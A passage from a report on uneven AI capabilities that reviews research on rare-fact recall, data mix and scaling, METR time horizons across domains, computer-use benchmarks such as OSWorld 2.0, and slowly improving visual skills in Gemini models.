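*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence on data frequency. It counts the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, the largest model in its family, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten matching documents and over 55% of those with about ten thousand. The count is rough because only 33% of the 300 documents checked contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

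To check whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves, the team looked at how well people answer them. Given the background text, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The team also removed all the relevant documents for samples of questions, which made up about 30% of one training collection, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had had few. This makes it likely that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy and isn't just correlated with it.

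Larger models learned more rare facts, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that matching people would take more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10^15, for competitive accuracy. They also doubted that more data would help much, because increasing a dataset fivefold usually brought only small gains and different collections of text tend to cover the same facts. The collections' counts of relevant documents had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

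Models' recall of rare facts barely improves with scale, but giving them the relevant text solves much of the problem. When the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer, the models, like people, did better on rare facts than on common ones. The models had trouble remembering the facts, not reading about them. A search tool could therefore close the gap without a larger model, although the one in the study was itself slightly worse at finding rare facts than common ones.

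By 2026 there were surveys of research on rare facts, such as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about models that process images. It found that performance tracked how much knowledge the training data covered more closely than how many kinds of tasks it contained. Adding questions and answers about a picture contributed little beyond what a good caption already provided. If this is right, a developer who wants to improve a weak visual skill should look for data with new content, not more exercises of the same kind.

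### When a larger share of the data does not help

Scarcity is not always the cause, however. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave partly trained models further training (fine-tuning) on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In chest X-rays, a model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had seen any of them during fine-tuning. But in images of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had seen none of them during fine-tuning.

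Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's poor initial performance on it predicted which groups would benefit. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how separately the model represents the groups. If its internal representations of two groups overlap, what it learns from one also works for the other, so the mix of groups in the training data hardly matters. Each group needs its own examples when the representations are far apart. They proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes, and found a matching correlation in their experiments.

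The result comes from classifiers with two possible answers, so it can't be transferred directly to language model pretraining. But it could explain why number of speakers and slope don't match perfectly. If a model represents a variety of English much like American English, that variety can improve along with American English even if it has few texts of its own. Similarly, a lagging skill could improve without special data if it relies on the same internal features as common skills, but it would need its own data if it relies on different features.

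### Larger models or more text

For the regional Englishes, Held and colleagues also separated the effect of a larger model from that of more text. Enlarging the model with the amount of text fixed changed the gaps much as in the main experiment. When they instead added text and kept the model the same size, prediction improved at nearly the same rate for all regions. They conclude that model size drives the changes in the gaps.

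The paper gives the amount of text used in the model-size test as 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main text, but about 500 million in a caption. The larger figure fits the rest of the experiment better. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 million parameters would use 3×10^17 FLOP on 500 million tokens, which is less than the experiment's smallest compute budget.

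This result complicates the explanation from data frequency. The law of Rolf and colleagues doesn't include model size, so it can account for parallel lines when text is added, but not for gaps that change as the model grows. One possible explanation is that model size and data frequency interact. A larger model gets more out of the text it has, so it may gain most on varieties with plenty of text, while a shortage of examples limits its gain on rare ones. It would then improve faster on American English than on Nigerian English even though the mix of text hasn't changed. If that is right, adding text to a large model should narrow the gap. The test with more text can't settle this, because its model had only 40 million parameters and may have been too small to benefit.

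Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the result on model size. They plotted a model's loss on one set of text, L_x, against its loss on another, L_y. If both losses fall with compute as power laws above irreducible errors E_x and E_y, compute drops out of the equations and leaves

L_y − E_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ, where κ = β_y / β_x

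When κ is 1, the reducible parts of both losses fall by the same proportion, and when κ is below 1, the reducible part of the loss on y falls by a smaller proportion. The curve therefore gives much the same information as the relative slope, even when the compute is unknown.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), changing one part of the training at a time. Using a different collection of training text shifted the curve substantially, and removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size or replacing the usual Transformer design with Mamba, a very different one, had little effect. If size has no effect, a small model trained on more text and a larger one trained on less should have the same gap between two skills whenever their overall loss is the same.

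The two results may be less opposed than they look. The changes that Held and colleagues found are mostly below one percent per tenfold increase in compute, which is easy to miss on a chart of losses. In their main comparisons, Mayilvahanan and colleagues average the loss over several tests, which may hide a change on one test. Both results are compatible with the view that the training text determines most of the relation between two skills and model size shifts it a little. Repeating the test with more text on models of several sizes would help settle the question.

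Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 open models and tried to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Predictions based on model size and the amount of training text improved by 3% to 28% when the mix of text and details of the model's design were added. Models whose training text was 15% to 25% code struck the best balance between language and programming tasks. This suggests that a developer who changes the mix can make one skill improve faster at the expense of another. The models differed in many ways at once, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

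Better text can also raise performance without changing the rate of improvement. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, switching to a collection filtered for educational content improved performance by a constant factor. If better text for a lagging skill had the same effect, it would raise that skill once, and the gap to the strong skills would then change at the same pace as before.

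### From small text models to current AI

The largest budget in the 255-model experiment was 10^20 FLOP. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* treats 10^25 FLOP as the budget of a modern pretraining run, which is 100,000 times larger, and runs above 10^26 FLOP are over a million times larger. A trend measured over two tenfold increases in compute would have to hold over five or six more to apply to runs that large, and researchers have no general reason to expect that. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a leading hypothesis is that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the data, and the exponents need not be universal.

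Even if the regional trends continued, the practical effect might be small. Suppose a model's loss is 5% higher on Nigerian English than on American English at 10^20 FLOP, and the gap grows by 0.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 FLOP the gap would be 9%. If loss on Nigerian English falls with an exponent of 0.10, a model would need about 2.4 times as much compute to make up that difference, which is a delay of about nine months at the growth rate Aschenbrenner assumed. The gap would be wider, but users in Nigeria would still soon have a model that predicts their English as well as today's predicts American English.

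Running out of text could matter more. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) argues that the standard scaling laws apply when text is plentiful and the model reads each piece once. It adds an overfitting term that grows with model size and shrinks with the number of different examples. With a fixed set of examples, the best achievable loss therefore gets worse beyond a certain model size. A developer training more on a rare skill would probably have to repeat its examples sooner than those of a common skill. If so, the rare skill could stop improving while the overall loss is still falling.

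The models also had no post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and no reinforcement learning, which can improve some skills far more than others. A gap that was narrowing in the experiment could therefore widen in a finished product, or the reverse.

A greater limitation for the debate about jaggedness is that the experiment compared losses on exam questions and written English, and included no task like counting where two lines cross. Held and colleagues say that researchers know little about how differences in text loss affect people who use the models. Their results don't show whether the gaps between AI models' well-known weaknesses and their strengths will close or widen.

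### Models that process images

There seems to be no published replication of the 255-model experiment yet. The closest controlled experiment on visual skills appeared a few weeks before that one. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to the same image-processing component, trained the combined system on the same pictures and tested it on 16 benchmarks. At an estimated 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run used about 8×10^21 FLOP for the text alone, about 80 times Held and colleagues' largest budget.

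Scores generally rose with both model size and the amount of training text. Scores on questions about general scenes and scientific knowledge improved steadily with both, while scores on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of training text. On a group of tasks that includes counting objects and judging spatial relations, the largest models gained disproportionately from more training text, while the small ones plateaued early.

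That last pattern is relevant to the regional Englishes, where giving a small model more text did not change the gaps. In the visual experiment, too, results from a small model alone would have been misleading about the effect of more text. However, Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences between curves may be noise.

The researchers also trained 16 models of the same size, each on one kind of text. The best results on the counting and spatial tasks came from models trained on text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or in descriptions of the visible world, such as writing about art and food. Adding more reasoning text kept improving visual reasoning, while the benefit of visual descriptions levelled off quickly. Perception depended more on the image-processing component and on the training with pictures. So if a developer uses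 extra compute only on the language component, a model may get steadily better at reasoning about what it sees while its perception improves much less.

*DISSECT* (2026) found a similar pattern in released models, comparing members of the InternVL3 family with 1 billion to 78 billion parameters on scientific images. On chemistry questions, the accuracy lost by reasoning directly from a picture, instead of first describing it in words, fell from 9.9 to 6.5 points as the models grew. The loss from misperceiving the picture barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7 points, though on biology questions it fell from 5.5 to 4.3. *DISSECT* attributes the lack of improvement in chemistry mainly to the image-processing component, which the models share. Some visual skills even decline as models grow. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found 13 types of question, across eight benchmarks,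 on which larger models did worse than smaller ones in several model families.

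## Weak and strong domains across successive frontier models

The controlled experiments used small models and mostly measured how well they predict text. Skills such as operating a computer or driving a car need much more capable systems, so the evidence on them comes from comparing released models by date. Comparing results from very different tests requires a common unit. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On software and research tasks, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

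### Time horizons in nine benchmarks

The follow-up from July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, applies the same measure to nine existing benchmarks, relying almost entirely on published scores. For each benchmark, the researchers estimated how long the tasks take people. They then assumed that a model's chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h)))

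Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, c is the chance of guessing the answer, and β sets how strongly length affects the chance of success. When t equals h and guessing is impossible, the chance of success is 50%.

If a benchmark's scores are available for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR can fit h and β together. Many leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR set β to 0.6, the average for its own software tasks, and searched for the h that reproduces the score. When β is 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

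The assumption matters most when a score is far from 50%. Suppose every task on a test takes people two minutes and a model scores 30%. With β at 0.6, its estimated horizon is 45 seconds. A true β of 0.3 would put the horizon at 17 seconds, and a true β of 1.2 would put it at 74 seconds. METR could check the shortcut against the full method on its own software tasks, and the two always agreed within a factor of two and usually within 25%.

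| Domain | Benchmarks | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming, software | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (Mock AIME about 3, METR's own tasks about 4) |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to the first group |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | not comparable, since the method differs | about 20 months |
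| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful value | none |

Self-driving improved the slowest, with a doubling time of 20 months. METR took the average distance Teslas drove between disengagements (moments when the driver has to take over) from a site that collects owners' records, and converted it into minutes of driving. The data cover only Tesla, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so the 20-month figure may not be representative of self-driving in general.

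The horizon is not a useful measure for video, because questions about long videos aren't necessarily much harder than questions about short clips. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gentle decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes.

METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy and has more confidence in the overall picture, in which no domain was clearly slowing down. Many of the human times are estimates. For MATH, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions, and for LiveCodeBench he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. METR also left out visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which might not be representative because people designed some of them to be harder for AIs than for humans. Most important for the two views, METR had hardly any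 domains with short horizons, so it says it doesn't know whether such domains will catch up or stagnate.

The trend in the strong domain also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its software suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For the period since 2024, the new doubling time is 89 days. Since changing the tasks within one domain can shift a horizon by half, a comparison between domains can easily be off by a factor of two.

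### A constant ratio and a constant delay

If computer use really improves at the same rate as software, its delay is easy to calculate. Let R be the ratio between the two horizons and d the doubling time they share. The weak domain needs log₂R doublings to reach the point where the strong one is now, so

delay = d · log₂R

A 100-fold gap is about 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the delay is about 27 months. A 40-fold gap is about 5.3 doublings, or about 21 months. METR describes computer use as roughly two years behind.

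Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in software and one minute in computer use, and the standard is an eight-hour working day. Software reaches that standard after 9 months and computer use after 36, a delay of 27 months. The delay is the same if the standard is a week or a month. The software horizon also stays 100 times as long as the computer-use horizon, so it is 800 hours when the computer-use horizon reaches eight hours.

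This result fits the transient view in that the weak domain reaches each human standard about two years after the strong one does. It also fits the lasting view, because AI remains a hundred times better at one kind of work than at the other, however far both advance. METR's data give little support to the strong version of the lasting view, since AI did improve at computer use.

With β at 0.6, a 100-fold difference in horizons is a constant difference of about 4 in log-odds on tasks of any given length. On a chart of percentages, however, the gap would appear to close, as in the earlier comparison of scales. On tasks where the model succeeds 98% of the time in the strong domain, it succeeds 48% of the time in the weak one. Twenty months later, the figures on the same tasks would be 99.9% and 95%, so the gap would have shrunk from 50 points to 5.

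The delay depends on the pace of progress as well as the ratio between the domains. If both domains doubled every 89 days, a 100-fold gap would mean a delay of 19 months. With the original seven-month doubling time, the delay would be nearly four years. Faster progress in both domains therefore shortens the delay but leaves the ratio unchanged.

Equal growth is also a fragile assumption. If the time horizon for computer use doubled every three months and the one for software every four, a 50-fold gap would close in less than six years. If the rates were swapped, the gap would grow to about 2,500-fold in the same time. METR's data are too noisy to tell these cases apart. Self-driving is clearly improving more slowly, with a 20-month doubling time that is far outside the range of the other domains. While Tesla's horizon doubles once, one that doubles every four months grows 32-fold.

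### Computer use in 2026

OSWorld, the main test behind METR's estimate for computer use, consists of short tasks on a real desktop, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. The model sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. People complete about 72% of the tasks, and a typical one takes them about two minutes. In a 2025 essay on the limits of time horizons, the research institute Epoch AI put the best model score at 42.5% and expected it to exceed 85% by the end of that year.

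That was somewhat too optimistic. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported that the frontier score was still 83.5%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the test. But by September, models were well past the human score. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran many models under the same conditions on 50 representative tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6%.

These scores include partial credit. *Work2Skill* (2026) points out that OSWorld's official "success rate" is an average that can count half-finished tasks. Partial credit makes little difference on this test. In five runs at low reasoning effort, Astra averaged 90.8% with partial credit and fully completed 87.2% of the tasks. It fully completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and never fully completed six. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 also had a top score of 91.6%, so this is probably close to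 the test's ceiling.

OSWorld 2.0, the successor benchmark, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts, emails and bank records while new messages arrive. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which determine partial credit, and a model must pass all of a task's checkpoints to fully complete it. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

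The scores have risen since. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collects results for newer models, mostly from developers' own reports. Its table also covers Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that combines using graphical software with programming, file handling and web access.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0, full | OSWorld 2.0, partial | Agents' Last Exam, full | Agents' Last Exam, partial |
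|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | 70.2% | 46.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 72.6% | 52.2% | 82.3% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the odds of success on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, roughly doubled for both partial credit and full completion. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work, the odds doubled only for partial credit. Full completion rose by three points, or two more of the 67 tasks. Professional work therefore improved about as fast as computer use when measured by partial credit, but its full completion rate barely changed. The OSWorld 2.0 figures are approximate because some appear to come from the full set of 108 tasks and others from a set of 82 that run offline.

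METR's shortcut roughly converts these scores into time horizons. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, a full-completion rate of 20.6% would correspond to a horizon of about 20 minutes, and 34.7% to about 46 minutes. In March 2025, METR's figures implied a horizon of around two minutes for computer use. Going from 2 to 20 minutes in 15 months takes 3.3 doublings, or one every four and a half months, which is close to the rate METR found. If the ratio between the two horizons were off by a factor of two, the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 months. The OSWorld 2.0 paper also reports that some tasks people find easy remain hard for agents, which weakens the link between task length and difficulty that the method relies on.

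Computer use has kept growing, but nobody can say whether it has narrowed the gap with software. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Sixteen hours is 48 times 20 minutes, so the ratio may have been about the same as in 2025. It may also have been much larger, since the software tests can no longer reliably measure the best models.

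The weakness within computer use has changed too. When the original OSWorld came out, more than 75% of the failures its creators examined involved clicking in the wrong place. In the 2026 tests, the agents could usually operate the software, but they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. The clicking problem largely went away, as the transient view predicts. Longer tasks then exposed other weaknesses that the old test had hardly measured, so "computer use" refers to somewhat different skills in 2025 and 2026.

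### Business judgment

Business strategy was one of Toner's examples of work that is hard to check and might therefore lag. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 open-ended questions from business-school cases. One question is whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution.

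Three frontier models scored between 81.6% and 88.4% with partial credit, but they met every item on the checklist for only 32% to 50% of the questions. Scores rose by roughly 23 points, apparently with partial credit, between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, which are about two years apart. The improvement extended beyond calculations, and fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all three frontier models.

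This is hard to reconcile with the idea that business judgment isn't improving. It is weaker evidence on whether the skill is catching up, because the study doesn't compare its rate of improvement with that of a strong skill, and checklist scores may reflect coverage more than judgment. An answer that mentions everything the instructor mentioned can still recommend the wrong thing. Patel and colleagues did have people write their own checklists and grade a sample of answers without seeing the automatic scores, which checks the grading but not whether a firm would do well to follow the advice.

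### General capability as the horizontal axis

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and a model's release date is a poor guide to it. Researchers can instead plot a skill against a model's general capability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues did this with 77 open models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

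Within each family, this general score S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The families differed in how much capability they got from their compute:

S = θ · log C + ν

C is the training compute, while θ and ν describe how efficiently a family uses it. If the log-odds of success on some skill equal a + b · S, the skill's slope against log compute is b · θ. A family with better data or methods may have a larger θ, which steepens the slopes of all its skills by the same factor and leaves the ratio of b between any two skills unchanged. We can therefore use this axis to compare the slopes of two skills across developers without knowing anyone's compute.

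The method can predict quite distant skills. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-4 to accurately predict its scores on tests of agents, and programming ability carried a lot of weight in the predictions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a related approach. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, and estimates how hard each benchmark is and how steeply its scores rise with capability.

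A shallow slope on this axis means that a skill gains little as models improve in general. Suppose a weak skill has a quarter of the slope of a strong one, and both start at 50%. When the strong skill reaches 88%, the weak one is at 62%. The weak skill still improves, and it could improve quickly over the years if general capability rises fast. But it won't catch up with the strong skill unless something other than general progress raises it.

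The axis is only as general as its benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used text benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, so a visual skill might have a shallow slope because the general score hardly reflects vision. Two models with equal overall ability can also have different strengths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score on OSWorld 2.0, 49.5% and 48.9%. GPT-5.5 led 51.2% to 43.9% on tasks that require visual and spatial precision, while Opus led 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks where the agent has to know when to stop and ask the user.

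This kind of chart can also help distinguish targeted training from general improvement, which a trend over time can't do. New models should stay on the same line if a skill improves only because models are getting better in general, but lie above it if developers have trained specifically for that skill.

### Why a trend over release dates is not a trend over compute

When models are compared by release date, differences in their scores reflect new data, methods and tools, and work on known weaknesses, as well as extra compute. Developers have done a lot of that work on computer use. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, recent frontier releases have increasingly prioritised computer use, and other teams train specialised models, often in practice environments they generate in large numbers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes one family of these models. The largest fully completed 21.2% of the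 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and earned 53.3% with partial credit, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model. A rise in computer-use scores since 2025 therefore reflects this targeted work as well as larger training runs.

Scores can rise without further training. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 practise with unfamiliar software and write down what they learn. These notes raised the share of 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks they fully completed from 37.8% to 42.7%, a gain of four tasks, without changing the models' parameters. The practice is aimed at the tasks in the test, so the gain might be smaller on unrelated work. A plot of the two results by date would still show a weak skill improving, even though training compute hadn't changed.

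The testing conditions can matter even more. Kimi K3's reported partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is 58.3%, but Aggarwal and colleagues measured at most 28.5% on their selection of 52 tasks. For Muse Spark 1.3 the two figures are 66.9% and 34.0%, while for Gemini 3.8 Flash they agree to within about a point. The selection of tasks is unlikely to explain such large differences for two models but not the third. More likely causes are the software around the model and the limits on its running time. A trend line that mixes scores from developers and independent testers could show a jump or decline unrelated to the models.

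A trend over time probably overstates what compute alone would do for a skill whose weakness has become well known, and it may understate the gains from better data for a weak skill that nobody has tried to improve.

The choice of benchmarks adds another bias. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would partly explain why METR found no stagnating domain. METR names management and nursing as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but its benchmarks cover hardly any of the key skills for either.

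## Skills that appear not to improve at all

METR found no stagnating domain in 2025, but it looked at hardly any weak domains. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington examined weak skills directly in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026). They gave nine cognitive tests to six Gemini models, and their abstract describes the models' "visual-perceptual organization" as "largely stagnant". If that is right, this skill shows the lack of improvement that the strong version of the lasting view predicts.

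### Nine tests and six Gemini models

The team first gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test for people. All six scored above the 99th percentile in working memory, but five scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. On Picture Completion, which asks what is missing from a picture, every model got a scaled score of 1, compared with a human average of 10. Because scores at the bottom of the scale hide any improvement, the team built its own 428-question benchmark, AIQ.

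AIQ's counterpart to Picture Completion is anomaly detection. The researchers generated pictures, edited out an essential part, such as a nose or a backpack's straps, and asked the model to pick the missing item from four options. In the algebra test, some scales balance with different shapes on each side, and the model must work out which shapes would balance another scale. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture. The last row of the table gives the gain in log-odds from the oldest model to the newest.

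| Gemini model | Anomaly detection (49 questions) | Pattern completion (45) | Algebra, picture (39) | Algebra, text (39) | Vocabulary (184) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 53% | 29% | 31% | 46% | 96% |
| 1.5 Pro | 55% | 36% | 28% | 62% | 97% |
| 2.5 Flash | 53% | 53% | 69% | 87% | 98% |
| 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 69% | 90% | 98% |
| 3.0 Flash | 69% | 84% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 3.1 Pro | 80% | 80% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
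| Gain in log-odds | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The other four tests measure working memory, for example by asking which option shows a string of digits in reverse order. Scores started between 39% and 67%, and all four had reached 100% by Gemini 3.0 Flash. The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so the gains on these tests can't be compared with gains on the others.

"Stagnant" fairly describes anomaly detection only for the first three models, which got 26, 27 and 26 of the 49 questions right. The next three got 31, 34 and 39. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 67% for the oldest model and 65% to 90% for the newest. The gain between them is 27 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 44 if the two results are treated as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lack of change among the first three models is much less certain than it looks, because by the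 same formula, the equal scores of 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash are compatible with a true change of up to 20 points in either direction.

Anomaly detection probably improved more slowly than text algebra. Its gain in log-odds was about 1.2, compared with 3.8, and correcting both scores for guessing changes these figures only to 1.5 and 4.1. But the algebra gain is imprecise, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 text problems right. One more mistake would have cut the gain to 3.1, and one fewer would have made it infinite. The 95% intervals run from about 0.3 to 2.1 for anomaly detection and from 1.7 to 5.9 for text algebra. The difference is just statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than usual because the comparison is between the test that improved least and one of those that improved most. The team's analysis doesn't show whether the two skills improved at different rates,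 since it estimates a single improvement for all nine tests together.

In Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' results, the picture version of the algebra test started 15 points behind the text version, fell 33 points behind with the second model and ended level at 97%. The picture version therefore gained more, in both percentage points and log-odds, although they describe its growth as "much slower and more constrained" than that of the text version. For most of the series it trailed the text version by one or two models, so its progress was delayed rather than flat. Both scores are now too close to the ceiling for this test to show a difference, so a gap could reappear on harder problems.

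The team also tested six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and reports that visual reasoning was similarly uneven. Two of the six could not process images, so each visual curve has only four points. For both companies, the trends follow model releases rather than compute alone. The Gemini series also alternates between smaller Flash models and larger Pro ones.

### A limit of the architecture or a lack of pictures

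Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the models' architecture. To notice that a backpack has no straps, a model has to know which parts of a scene are essential, and they think this takes an internal model of the world, not just statistical pattern matching. They speculate that current designs can't build the kind of integrated representation that the hippocampus, a brain region, supports in people. If so, anomaly detection may be one of the problems that more data and compute won't solve. Their other, less drastic explanation is that the models have seen too little visual training data.

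Their experiment varied neither the architecture nor the training pictures, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The rise from 53% to 80% counts against a hard architectural limit, unless Google changed the relevant part of the design along the way. The argument about missing parts of a scene rests on one 49-question test, which the team scaled against other models rather than people, so we don't know how far 80% is from a human score.

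### Four causes of a flat curve

Even when a skill's curve really is flat, more compute may or may not help, depending on why it is flat. There are at least four possible causes.

Sometimes a skill doesn't improve because the information it requires never reaches the model. In a model that processes images, an encoder first converts each picture into a limited set of numbers. If the encoder loses the one small detail that distinguishes two pictures, both become the same numbers, and a model of any size will treat them alike. More compute can't fix this, but an encoder that preserves more detail can. Researchers still have to check what the encoder passes on before concluding that it is the cause. In the line-crossing test, the encoders of two small models kept enough information to count the crossings, and the failure came at a later step.

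Letters are a milder case of missing information. A language model receives each token, a word or a piece of one, as a single code and doesn't see the spelling. But each token always stands for the same letters, so a model can learn them from text that spells words out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 no points for letter skills and attributed its trouble with parts of words to tokens. GPT-5 got full marks, although letter skills were worth only one point out of a hundred. More compute alone could plausibly make letter skills improve, because a larger model can memorise more spellings.

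A model may also fail to acquire a skill because its training doesn't reward it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows this in very small networks. Each network saw boards on which four weights had landed in five slots, and had to predict the type of the next board. Only the total weight in slot 1 mattered for the prediction. After training, a simple classifier could read that total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but could read the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. Training had made those other totals harder to read. In another experiment, a component started out computing all five totals exactly, and a single training step aimed only at the prediction made it inexact.

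Spending more compute on the same objective would not improve such a network's performance on the other totals, because that objective does not reward learning them. A new objective could improve it. Tsiokos has not tested whether larger systems behave this way. Language models train on such varied text that few skills can lack a training signal entirely, and a faint signal would produce slow progress, which a small test can't distinguish from none.

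A third possibility is that the system can't keep what it learns after training. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so extra training compute increases the model's knowledge at release but can't make it retain what users tell it afterward. Better models may still get more out of substitutes such as written notes.

Finally, the test may be too hard to show progress, which is the floor effect discussed earlier. Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro both scored at the bottom of the scale on the human Picture Completion test, yet they scored 53% and 55% on the AIQ version, where guessing gives 25%. The two tests differ in their pictures and scoring, but the models evidently had some ability that the human test didn't detect. Compute alone can make progress visible once the skill has improved enough to lift scores off the bottom of the scale, and an easier test can do so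 immediately.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances needed to fix these weaknesses into three sizes: incremental engineering, breakthroughs like the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts like the pretrained Transformer. A weakness that needs a breakthrough or a paradigm shift would show no improvement in any experiment that changed only the compute, but it could still disappear within a few years.

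### Cognitive dark matter

A missing training signal may explain weaknesses well beyond those of the networks in Tsiokos's experiment. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that it is the main source of jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's skills. AI models learn mostly from people's writing and other records they leave, which seldom show the thinking behind them. Someone who notices a mistake, drops a plan and starts again usually publishes only the finished version. Mineault and colleagues use "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They list metacognition (monitoring one's own work), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (going from observations to a new explanation), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

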